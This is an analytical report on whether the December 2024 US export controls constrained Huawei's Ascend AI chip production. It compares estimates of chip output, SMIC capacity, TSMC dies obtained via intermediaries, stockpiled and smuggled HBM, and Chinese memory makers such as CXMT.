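SMIC's revenue was $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a third more than a year earlier, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%*, 2026). Its gross margin rose from 22 to 29.9 per cent, and it used 97.3 per cent of its capacity. SMIC expected the margin to fall to between 26 and 28 per cent in the fourth quarter.

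Total capacity reached 1.117 million wafers a month, up from the 1.02 million given in *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits* for the third quarter of 2025. SMIC states these totals in 200 mm wafers, which have less than half the area of the 300 mm wafers used for advanced chips. SemiAnalysis' 45,000 advanced wafers equal about 101,000 of the smaller ones, or about a tenth of SMIC's capacity in late 2025, so the results mostly reflect older chips.

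Demand from AI companies does little to change this. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributes the unexpectedly high revenue to AI-related products such as power-management, specialty memory and controller chips. Data centres need these chips too, but none of them are AI processors. Revenue per wafer rose by about 11 per cent over the year, which could reflect more 7 nm production, higher prices or a different mix of older chips.

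SMIC's accounts show that, contrary to some claims, export controls have not left the company in financial trouble. The accounts cannot show whether the December rules reduced its output of advanced chips, because SMIC breaks down its wafer sales by use, such as phones or cars, rather than by process.

### From 200,000 to 812,000 Ascend chips

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 AI chip output differ by a factor of four. The lowest came from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, at a congressional hearing on 12 June 2025. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes him as putting Ascend "production capacity" for the year "at or below 200,000". Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he also said this should not give Congress "a false sense of security", because China was catching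 up quickly.

SemiAnalysis rejected Kessler's figure in September. Its own estimate is 805,000 chips, of which 653,000 are 910Cs and the other 152,000 are presumably mostly 910Bs. Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 is only weak confirmation, because Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for several of its inputs.

The market research firm IDC provides a better check because it reported after the year had ended. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives IDC's count as about 812,000 Huawei chips, out of roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China. IDC and SemiAnalysis agree, which makes a total near 800,000 fairly credible, though The Decoder does not divide IDC's count between the 910B and the 910C.

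Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* appears to give a much lower figure, but that figure covers only the 910C. People familiar with Huawei's plans said it would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. That implies about 300,000 for 2025, and Huawei had told customers to expect 200,000 for sale and about 100,000 for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects.

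Bloomberg's sources also said that Huawei would use up to 1 million dies in 2025, including some from stock. Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million dies for 2026 exactly matches the planned 600,000 910Cs, with two dies each, plus 100,000 chips of a newer design, with four each. On the same basis, 300,000 910Cs took 600,000 dies in 2025, leaving up to 400,000. The 910B has one die, so Huawei could have made up to 400,000 of those, bringing the total to about 700,000 chips.

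| Source | What it covers | Chips | Dies in those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, via Bloomberg Law | Ascend production capacity | at most 200,000 | 200,000 to 400,000 at most |
| Financial Times, via TechPowerUp | planned output: 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs | 400,000 | 500,000 |
| Bloomberg | 910Cs, plus 910Bs from any remaining dies | up to about 700,000 | up to 1 million |
| SemiAnalysis | all Ascend shipments | 805,000 | about 1.46 million |
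| IDC, via The Decoder | all Huawei AI chips shipped | 812,000 | unknown |

Bloomberg's and SemiAnalysis' estimates are fairly close in chips but further apart in dies, because SemiAnalysis counts more than twice as many 910Cs. Timing may explain some of the difference. Huawei gave its customers the figure of 200,000 earlier in the year, and Bloomberg reports that output improved meaningfully over the summer. SemiAnalysis' estimate dates from early September, so it was partly a forecast. Either mix of chips could produce IDC's total, so that total doesn't show which estimate is more accurate.

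Kessler's figure of 200,000 is harder to reconcile with the others. He may have counted only 910Cs, which use two dies each. The planned output reported by the Financial Times would take 500,000 dies, enough for 250,000 of these chips if Huawei made nothing else, which is not far from Kessler's figure. His figure may also have been out of date by the autumn.

But the phrase "production capacity" suggests another explanation. An official asked what China could make might reasonably leave out a stock of dies from TSMC. Making 200,000 910Cs from SMIC's dies alone would have taken about 533,000 working dies, if a quarter of packages failed. At a 40 per cent yield, that is about 1,400 wafers a month, or 3 per cent of the capacity SemiAnalysis estimates. SMIC might well have given Ascend no more than that while Huawei still had dies from TSMC.

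The administration later relied on a higher assessment of Huawei. In December 2025 the House China Select Committee (2025) wrote to the commerce secretary about the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to China. The letter quotes press reports that officials had considered estimates of Huawei's production capacity and had found one of Huawei's large systems as good as an Nvidia equivalent. Each assessment suited the policy of the time, since the department was defending its controls when it gave the low estimate in June and the administration was relaxing them in December. Without the calculations behind them, both assessments deserve less weight than IDC's count.

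### The 910C teardown

TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had obtained a 910C and completed its first analyses. In October, Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found processor dies from TSMC and an older generation of HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix in multiple samples. Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025 therefore depended, at least in part, on foreign companies for both processing and memory.

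The older memory is consistent with Chinese firms using the stockpile they built up before the ban. The SK Hynix stacks also support SemiAnalysis' view that China had sources other than Samsung. But the age of the design does not prove when the stacks were made or entered China, so the teardown alone cannot rule out smuggling. The samples also may not be typical of hundreds of thousands of chips.

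According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the dies matched one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024 and were not a newer product, and that it had since stopped making and selling them. The Korea Times (2024) reports that TSMC notified the American and Taiwanese governments of a possible breach of export controls that same October. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, and Huawei denied having produced any chips through TSMC after the 2020 restrictions took effect.

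Huawei obtained the dies through an intermediary, which Epoch AI identifies as Sophgo and calls a shell company. Epoch AI puts the 2024 purchases at roughly $500 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million dies, which it could use in either the 910B or the 910C, and writes that Ascend production "would be much lower" without them.

This was a serious failure of enforcement, but not of the December rules. The foreign direct product rule that the United States applied to Huawei in 2020 already prohibited the sales, and TSMC had stopped them before BIS issued the December package. Better checks on TSMC's customers would have helped. Issuing the package in August would not obviously have helped, because a company that concealed its customer from TSMC under one rule could have done so under another.

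Such checks may still be inadequate. SemiAnalysis believes Huawei has continued using shell companies to have TSMC make network switches and a 5 nm data-centre processor. If so, this helps Ascend indirectly, because SMIC does not have to use its scarce capacity for those chips.

### How far the TSMC dies went

SemiAnalysis' figures can be used to estimate roughly how much Huawei needed SMIC. The 805,000 chips of 2025 contained about 1.46 million dies. Most of the 507,000 chips shipped in 2024 were single-die 910Bs, so the 2024 chips contained between about 510,000 and 760,000 dies. That makes 2.0 to 2.2 million over the two years. If a fifth of packages failed and their dies were lost, Huawei used 2.5 to 2.8 million dies.

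Huawei had a stock of more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. On these figures, that stock could have supplied every Ascend chip Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025, without any dies from SMIC.

That is an upper limit, and SMIC certainly made some of the dies. In the same article, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to produce roughly 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. If SMIC had made that many in addition to TSMC's 2.9 million, Huawei would have ended 2025 with at least 2.6 million unused. But SemiAnalysis also expected the TSMC stock to run out by about June 2026, even though it thought a lack of memory would limit Huawei to some 300,000 chips that year. These estimates conflict unless Huawei was using TSMC's dies first and stockpiling SMIC's. The estimate of SMIC's production may also include some of TSMC's dies.

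SMIC could therefore have made anywhere from very few to most of the chips shipped in 2025. TechInsights found TSMC dies in several of the samples it took apart, which suggests that SMIC's share was low, but it examined too few chips to establish a percentage. Dies made by TSMC in Taiwan may account for most of the rise in Huawei's shipments, which critics of the December rules often cite as proof that SMIC overcame them.

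### Older tools at SMIC

The dies SMIC made in 2025 are weak evidence of the December rules' effect. Chipmakers install their machines long before they sell any chips, so most of SMIC's advanced production that year must have come from equipment it acquired before the rules.

SemiAnalysis attributes part of this stock to delays by Japan and the Netherlands, which often took six months to match American controls and sometimes never did. Many of those delays occurred under the 2022 and 2023 rules, so issuing the December rules earlier would not have prevented them.

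The stricter licensing of SMIC's purchases might still have delayed new lines in 2025 or left existing ones short of American parts, which would appear as stalled expansion or falling yields. Bloomberg's sources described yields as underwhelming in September 2025, but they also said that output had improved, and SMIC introduced N+3 that autumn. There was no visible setback, but production might have grown faster without the rules, and public estimates of capacity vary far too much to show a loss of, for example, 10 per cent.

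### Memory in the 2025 chips

The December rules are more closely linked to Huawei's memory supply. Chinese companies were not yet producing meaningful quantities of HBM, so Huawei had to use Korean memory that it had bought before the deadline or obtained illegally afterwards. According to TrendForce's summary, CSIS's sources said Huawei had internally assessed that its stock would last for a full year's production.

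China seems to have obtained more HBM through a gap in the rules, which exempt memory already packaged with a processor. SemiAnalysis reports that after the ban took effect, two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. The exemption probably explains why they shipped chips that did not work. SemiAnalysis thinks this particular trade stopped after it exposed the arrangement.

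Epoch AI describes the smuggling as alleged and estimates its size by treating unusual increases in the two companies' revenue as sales of restricted memory. By this speculative method, smuggled memory was enough for about 150,000 910Cs in 2025, or nearly a quarter of SemiAnalysis' total for that chip. If the estimate is even roughly right, this is the clearest evidence in the 2025 figures that the rules' wording weakened the controls. BIS could have kept the exemption for Nvidia's H20 and still required a licence for packages in which the processor did not work.

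It is less clear whether a shortage of memory limited output that year. SemiAnalysis says that it did and that Huawei could easily have made more than 805,000 chips from the available dies. Bloomberg's sources blamed SMIC's yields and the difficulty of joining two dies in one package. By Epoch AI's accounting, Huawei still had 2.8 million memory stacks at the start of 2026. That fits Bloomberg's explanation better, since a company short of memory would be unlikely to have left that much unused.

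However, Epoch AI's estimate of what was left of the stockpile depends on how much Huawei had already used in 2024. If all the chips shipped that year drew on the 10.4 million stacks that Epoch AI allots to Huawei, then the shipments SemiAnalysis estimates for the two years would have used about 9.8 million, leaving only 600,000. Memory could then have become scarce towards the end of 2025. Either way, the ban did little to reduce Huawei's output for most of the year.

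### Judging the rules by 2025 output

The Korean memory supports the criticism that the rules came late. Without the stacks bought during the months of bargaining and the grace period, Huawei would probably have finished fewer chips in 2025, however many dies it had. The TSMC dies do not support that criticism in the same way, because Huawei got them through an enforcement failure, but without them much of the memory might have had no processor to go with it. Chips that depended on both the enforcement failure and the late rule should not be attributed in full to each.

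Defenders of the December 2024 rules also can't claim success from the 2025 shipment totals. Huawei shipped about 800,000 chips, far fewer than Nvidia's 4.5 million by Epoch AI's count, but earlier controls caused SMIC's low yields and lack of extreme ultraviolet machines. The December rules had hardly begun to affect component supply.

The Ascend 950 is a better test of the rules because Epoch AI expects it to depend much more on SMIC for its dies, and its memory has to come from Chinese suppliers or smugglers. Huawei began mass production of the first version in early 2026, more than a year after the rules took effect.

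## Models of Huawei's output with and without the memory ban

Huawei shipped more AI chips in 2025 than in 2024, so the strongest evidence for the memory ban comes from models of how many more chips Huawei could have made with enough memory. SemiAnalysis published one in September 2025, and Epoch AI published another in 2026. In both models, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than processor dies, is the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026.

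### SemiAnalysis' forecast for 2026

SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and to depend on CXMT after that. It forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026. Each of Huawei's 910C chips uses eight stacks, so that is enough for 250,000 chips. SemiAnalysis gave a range of 250,000 to 300,000, but the upper end would take 2.4 million stacks, and the range does not account for packages that fail. Even 300,000 chips would be more than 60 per cent below the 805,000 that SemiAnalysis estimated for 2025.

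SemiAnalysis then estimated Huawei's output without the memory limit. If Huawei could pair every available processor die with HBM, it would make 1,175,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026.

China's negotiators seem to have shared this view of the bottleneck. SemiAnalysis reports that in trade talks they asked Washington to relax its HBM restrictions but did not ask it to restore access to TSMC or lithography machines. This evidence is only suggestive, because negotiators also ask for what they think they can get.

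### What 5 million chips would have required

Five million 910Cs contain 10 million processor dies. To make that many in a year at a 40 per cent yield, SMIC would need about 26,000 wafers a month, or 33,000 if a fifth of packages failed. Ascend would have taken about half of the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC in 2026, leaving less for phone processors and other companies' AI chips. With the lower capacity given by Nikkei's sources, SMIC could not have made 5 million chips at that yield. SemiAnalysis probably assumed a higher yield. The 20,000 wafers a month in its baseline forecast would provide 10 million dies a year if slightly more than half worked.

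It is harder to explain where the memory would have come from. Five million 910Cs need 40 million stacks of HBM, three times the entire Chinese stockpile. Before the rush of December 2024, Samsung sold China about 400,000 stacks a month, or 4.8 million a year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and to use 52 per cent of the world's HBM. At eight stacks each, those chips need 47 million stacks. Huawei would have had to buy almost as many stacks as Nvidia, though smaller ones, during a worldwide shortage.

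Huawei would also have had to find enough customers. Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) puts the price of a 910C board at about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year. Five million boards at that price would have cost $67 billion, more than the $50 billion Reuters gives for China's whole AI chip market.

The figure of 5 million therefore shows how far the supply of processor dies could exceed the supply of memory. Without the December rules, Huawei would still have had to compete for HBM and pay for it, and SMIC would still have been under earlier controls, so the figure does not describe what would have happened without the rules.

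### Four sources of memory in 2026

Epoch AI starts from the memory Huawei could obtain and assigns each kind to a chip that can use it. Its median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips.

Half of these chips, 750,000, are 950PRs. Epoch AI takes that number from a report of Huawei's plans. The 950PR appears to use no HBM. Its memory holds 128 gigabytes, the same as the 910C's, but delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, half the 910C's rate. Epoch AI thinks this memory resembles LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, which CXMT was already making in large quantities.

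Huawei built the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a language model reads the user's request. The chip processes many words of the request at once, so it uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations, and slow memory delays it less. Decoding, the stage in which the model writes its answer, depends much more on memory speed, so Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, the version of the chip that handles decoding.

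Sources disagree about whether the 950PR's memory, which Huawei calls HiBL 1.0, is HBM. TrendForce, citing the Chinese site 163.com, describes it as HBM that Huawei developed itself, and Reuters also calls it proprietary HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is not HBM, partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the processor. It allows that CXMT may have designed something between HBM and ordinary memory. The memory's low speed also supports Epoch AI's reading. But if HiBL 1.0 is HBM, Huawei has found a far larger source of it than either model allows for, and the case that the ban constrains Huawei becomes much weaker.

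Another 430,000 chips are 910Cs with Samsung's older memory. The stockpile left at the start of 2026 accounts for 280,000 of them under Epoch AI's main assumptions. Epoch AI adds the other 150,000 to adjust for smuggling. It assumes that smuggled memory went into 910Cs in 2025, which saved the same amount of stockpiled memory for 2026.

In Epoch AI's model, Chinese-made HBM supports 240,000 950DTs. Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis' estimate that CXMT would devote 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and 30,000 at the end of 2026. It assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of the resulting memory and all of XMC's output, which it assumes is a tenth of CXMT's.

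Two assumptions about timing affect the estimate more than either share does. Epoch AI treats 30,000 as the rate CXMT reaches in December rather than its average for the year. It also applies its five-month lag from memory wafer to finished chip, so chips completed in 2026 use wafers begun between August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT was still far below its target. Without these two assumptions, the estimate would be four times as high, and Chinese HBM would support nearly a million 950DTs.

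The last 80,000 chips are 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM. Epoch AI estimates the amount using the same speculative method it used for 2025.

### From chips to computing power

Epoch AI compares these chips with Nvidia's by expressing each as a fraction of an H100, which first shipped in 2022. It divides the chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. A 950 reaches 1,000 trillion operations a second and an H100 reaches 1,979 trillion, so a 950 counts as about half an H100. The 910C cannot work directly with 8-bit numbers, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit rates instead. Its total implies that a 910C counts as about 0.79 of an H100, more than the newer 950, which has much less silicon.

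Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents. The table breaks down that total by source of memory and adds a second conversion based on memory bandwidth, relative to the H100's 3.35 terabytes a second. The breakdown is approximate and follows from the chip specifications.

| Memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents by arithmetic | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
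| Slower non-HBM memory | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | 360,000 |
| Stockpiled or earlier smuggled HBM | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | 410,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | 285,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 1,150,000 |

On these figures, foreign memory still accounts for about 43 per cent of Huawei's computing power in 2026, and Chinese HBM for only 14 per cent.

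Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power. Even at the favourable end of Epoch AI's range, the figure is 6 per cent. Nvidia sells about four times as many chips, and each is six to seven times as powerful.

### The projection to 2028

Epoch AI's projection for later years covers only chips with Chinese HBM and excludes the stockpile, smuggling and the 950PR. In that projection, Huawei makes about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's nearly 100 million.

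The 2026 figure comparable to that million is about 120,000, not the 880,000, so Epoch AI expects this part of Huawei's output to grow roughly eightfold in two years. It expects CXMT's output of HBM wafers to rise to 55,000 a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028, while Huawei's share of the memory falls to 65 per cent because other Chinese chip designers want it too.

The reasons for the gap also change. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, and its chips perform 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as Huawei's, which together make a gap of nearly 200 times. For 2028 Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much memory and 9 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, a gap of about 100 times. By then Huawei's weaker processors would hold it back nearly as much as its memory shortage, and an HBM ban does not directly restrict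 processors. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers could provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

Huawei has since sped up its schedule, announcing in September that the training version of its next processor, the Ascend 960, would arrive three quarters early (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Having a better processor sooner would let Huawei get more computing from each gigabyte of memory, which could raise Epoch AI's figure for 2027. It would not give Huawei more memory, and the company acknowledged at the same event that it could not meet demand.

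### Testing the forecasts against 2026

Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from somewhat more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to a Reuters account of IDC's report relayed by 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). That is nearly twice what SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make from Chinese HBM in the whole year.

SemiAnalysis's forecast was conditional on no HBM being smuggled, and smuggling explains a little of the forecast's error. Leftover Samsung memory explains more. SemiAnalysis's largest error was to dismiss chip designs using LPDDR, which it judged unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use. Huawei used this slower memory for tasks it could handle and planned to use it in half of its 2026 chips.

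SemiAnalysis' forecast for Chinese HBM alone, 250,000 to 300,000 chips, is closer to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000, but the match is weak evidence that the forecast was right. Nobody has counted those 240,000 chips, and Epoch AI calculated the number from SemiAnalysis' own estimates of CXMT's wafers. The two figures also refer to different chips. SemiAnalysis' is for the 910C, which holds 128 gigabytes of memory, and Epoch AI's is for the 950DT, which holds 96. Measured in gigabytes, Epoch AI's figure is more than a quarter below the bottom of SemiAnalysis' range.

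Both may be too high. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reports that CXMT, which had aimed to launch its HBM3 in the first half of 2026, had not yet placed orders for mass production. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume and that Huawei had not named the source of its HBM. If Chinese suppliers contributed almost nothing and Huawei has no undisclosed supplier, Epoch AI's total falls to about 1.26 million chips.

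Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips for 2026 matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report. To reach that total, Huawei would have to ship 928,000 in the second half of the year, 62 per cent more than in the first. By IDC's count, Huawei also shipped more in the second half of 2025 than in the first, and the same pattern in 2026 would produce a total between 1.16 and 1.55 million.

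Huawei's revenue forecast points towards the lower part of that range. Arámburo of Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported in May that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders it already had. At the prices Reuters gives for the start of the year, Epoch AI's 950PRs and 910Cs alone would bring in $12.5 billion. The 950DTs would add $12 billion at the price Huawei was quoting in September. The forecast therefore suggests about 1.2 million chips and few 950DTs. However, Huawei did not plan to launch the 950DT until the fourth quarter, so customers may have ordered it after Huawei made this forecast.

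Either total would be well above the 2025 figure. The ban did not make Huawei's output fall in 2026, although SemiAnalysis had predicted that it would if there was no smuggling.

### Evidence that memory was scarce

Huawei's output can grow under the ban and still be smaller than it would have been without it. Prices, which do not depend on either model, support the rules' defenders. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Chinese chipmakers had turned to the grey market for HBM since the December 2024 controls, and that this memory typically cost several times what buyers outside China paid. A worldwide shortage was raising prices for everyone, but one would expect a ban to produce this gap between Chinese and foreign buyers.

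Chip designers were passing on the cost. Huawei raised its indicated price for a 950DT card by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 when it found that the 950DT might match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. At the September price, the 950DT offers only about half the B300's bandwidth per dollar. The price of a 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 110,000. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that customers could no longer get one.

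High prices could also mean that SMIC was short of capacity, but its supply of wafers probably was not the bottleneck. If 40 per cent of 910C dies and 58 per cent of the smaller 950 dies work, and a fifth of packages fail, Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would need roughly 5,500 wafers a month. That is 12 per cent of SemiAnalysis' figure for SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025, and little more than a quarter of Nikkei's lower figure. Yields on the newer process may be much worse, but halving them for the 950 raises the requirement to about 8,300 wafers a month, still below both capacity figures. Packaging could be a bottleneck instead, though there is little public evidence about that.

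### Bandwidth and large linked systems

Peak arithmetic is a poor measure for work limited mainly by memory bandwidth. Huawei does better by bandwidth, though it remains far behind Nvidia on both measures. The total in the table, 1.15 million H100-equivalents by bandwidth, is about 5.6 per cent of Nvidia's output, compared with 3.8 per cent by arithmetic. For chips with Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of bandwidth at 1.4 per cent in 2026 and 3.2 per cent in 2028.

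Huawei also compensates for weak chips by linking many of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend chips, compared with 72 processors in a standard Nvidia rack, and Huawei planned to ship a system of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026. Every processor in the Nvidia rack can exchange data with the others at full speed. Huawei cannot do this with thousands of chips, so data moving between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. If the software keeps most of the traffic local, the design suits models made of many specialised parts, which engineers can spread across the system.

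Linking chips lets users get more of their peak performance but does not increase the number of chips. If Huawei's customers achieved 60 per cent of peak and Nvidia's only 30, Huawei's share of usable computing power would double but remain below 8 per cent. Huawei's share of usable computing power may instead be lower than its share of peak performance, because Nvidia's software is more mature. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers present, could not finish a run and went back to Nvidia.

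The comparison with Nvidia's worldwide output is also a poor guide to competition inside China. In the first half of 2026 Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators there, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the resulting market shares. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports Huawei executive Eric Xu's claim that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in Chinese sales. IDC's count contradicts him for the first half, though he could be right about later months or about another measure. A large share of units also does not mean a large share of the most demanding work, a distinction Li (2026) draws in the title *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

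### Shared data and other controls

Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for its figures on both CXMT's wafers and the stockpile, so if SemiAnalysis has misjudged CXMT, both models are wrong in the same direction. SemiAnalysis also openly argues for tighter controls, so although its numbers shouldn't be dismissed, figures from other sources would be useful. IDC's shipment count and Reuters' price reports deserve more weight than the agreement between the models.

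A more serious objection is that most of the gap with Nvidia has other causes. Controls from well before December 2024 keep extreme ultraviolet machines out of SMIC's factories, which limits how powerful Huawei's processors can be. If unlimited memory had allowed Huawei to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, as many as Nvidia, with the same mix of models, they would have provided 15 per cent of Nvidia's computing power. SemiAnalysis' 5 million 910Cs would have provided 17 per cent. Defenders of the December rules who cite the 25-fold gap are therefore attributing to those rules the effects of earlier controls and of Nvidia's skill in chip design.

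### No ban, or an earlier one

Measuring the ban's effect requires an estimate of how much HBM Huawei would have bought without it. The earlier rate of 400,000 stacks a month is a starting point. SemiAnalysis says Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in December 2024, which equals seventeen and a half months of purchases at that rate. If Chinese demand had stayed level, a buyer with that reserve would not have run short until the middle of 2026. But demand was growing, and at twice the earlier rate the reserve would have lasted less than nine months. Samsung may also have shipped fewer stacks than SemiAnalysis says. Still, the calculation fits the rise in output in 2025 and the sharp price increases in the summer of 2026.

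Suppose Samsung had sold China 800,000 stacks a month. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about Huawei's share and packaging losses, Huawei could then have made about 770,000 910Cs in 2026, worth 610,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that foreign memory from the stockpile and smuggling is enough for 380,000. The ban would then have reduced Huawei's total output by 230,000 H100-equivalents, or about a fifth. If purchases had instead grown to four times the earlier rate, the reduction would be nearly half. Both estimates assume that Huawei would have made just as many 950PRs without a ban, which is doubtful, so they probably overstate the loss. They are still a better guide to the ban's effect than the figure of 5 million, and they suggest that the effect was substantial but late. The loss should grow in 2027, when the stockpile is gone.

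The same models are also the best evidence that the rules came too late. The Bureau of Industry and Security could have restricted HBM in its October 2023 rules. Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile supported 300,000 910Bs and 890,000 910Cs between late 2024 and the end of 2026. If a 910B, which has one die, counts as half a 910C, these chips equal about 820,000 H100s, nearly as much as Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026. Without the stockpile, Huawei would have had only enough smuggled memory to make about 150,000 910Cs in 2025 instead of 610,000, and it would have made none in 2026 instead of 430,000.

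Those are upper limits because they assume that every stack in the stockpile arrived after the earlier ban would have started, and that Chinese firms would not have rushed to buy beforehand. Reuters' sources said the stockpiling picked up in early 2024, which supports the first assumption. The second would hold only if the ban had come as a surprise and applied at once. With months of leaks and a grace period, a ban in late 2023 would also have led Chinese firms to stockpile, limited by what Samsung had available.

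Huawei would also have adapted sooner. It put the 950PR into mass production in March 2026, fifteen months after the actual ban and about twenty months after the press first reported one. On the same schedule, a ban in December 2023 might have led to a similar chip by mid-2025. But SMIC chips made on the 950's process first appeared in phones in late 2025, so Huawei would have had to use an older process or wait. Some of the lost production would only have been delayed, because Huawei could have stored its TSMC processor dies until it found memory for them.

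## Chinese memory makers and allied controls after the rules

Two years of events now provide evidence on whether the December 2024 rules were too weak. If the gaps in the rules mattered, Chinese memory makers should have used them by now. The most important case is CXMT, which the drafters left off the Entity List after months of argument.

BIS has still not listed the company. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis called the omission a failure of the Biden administration that its successor needed to fix "immediately". That successor has now been in office for almost two years. The omission began as a concession in the December package and has become the policy of two administrations, but the package can be faulted only for the original concession.

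### CXMT's growth in ordinary memory

CXMT grew by between a quarter and two-thirds in less than a year under the new rules, depending on the starting figure. Around the time of the rules, according to TrendForce, it ran two factories in Hefei. One made an older generation of memory at 100,000 wafers a month, and the other made the newer DDR5 at 50,000, with about 80 per cent of the DDR5 chips working. Other reports put its total at 200,000 wafers a month in 2024. By September 2025 SemiAnalysis put it at slightly over 250,000 and expected 300,000 by the end of the year.

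SemiAnalysis also forecast 257,000 wafers a month for 2026, just under 15 per cent of world production. That is hard to reconcile with 300,000 at the end of 2025 unless the lower number is output and the higher one is capacity. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue at about 10 per cent, the fourth-largest. This is less than its share of wafers, so CXMT probably earns less per wafer than its Korean and American rivals.

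Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) reports that CXMT's newest low-power phone memory transfers up to 10,667 megabits a second on each data line, the same as mainstream flagship products from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Server memory remained a weakness. In July 2026, the company was planning to raise $4.3 billion through an IPO in Shanghai.

This growth may have helped Huawei more than CXMT's work on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If CXMT supplies the phone-type memory that Huawei's 950PR appears to use, as Epoch AI thinks possible, BIS cut off Huawei's supply of HBM but left its most likely source of a substitute free to buy most ordinary equipment.

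Listing CXMT in December 2024 probably would not have prevented its expansion at first. The company had expected to be listed and had stockpiled years' worth of tools, so it could have kept installing machines through 2025 and 2026. Losing American spare parts and engineers would have hurt it sooner. A listing would most likely have made the expansion slower and less efficient, with the larger effect still to come.

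### HBM3E with yields of 20 to 30 per cent

CXMT has developed new generations of HBM faster than it has scaled up production. Notebookcheck reported that CXMT had produced HBM2 and was working towards HBM3, which it could produce in 2026 or 2027. It then sent HBM3 samples to Huawei, according to Wccftech's *China CXMT Ships Out Pivotal HBM3 Samples to Huawei*. By late August 2026 it was making small quantities of HBM3E, the next generation, and planned to expand production in 2027. Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips*, relaying a report by The Information, adds that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head were testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027.

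On 28 October, Reuters reported that only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70 per cent at SK Hynix, according to two people familiar with the matter. One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E in tests. Popa, who relays the story, writes that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months and that its memory would probably cost more than comparable foreign products. CXMT had sent customers two versions, the second meant to improve yields.

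The October account that the company was two months from starting to make HBM3E seems to contradict the August account that it was already doing so. Presumably the August chips were samples and the October sources meant production for sale.

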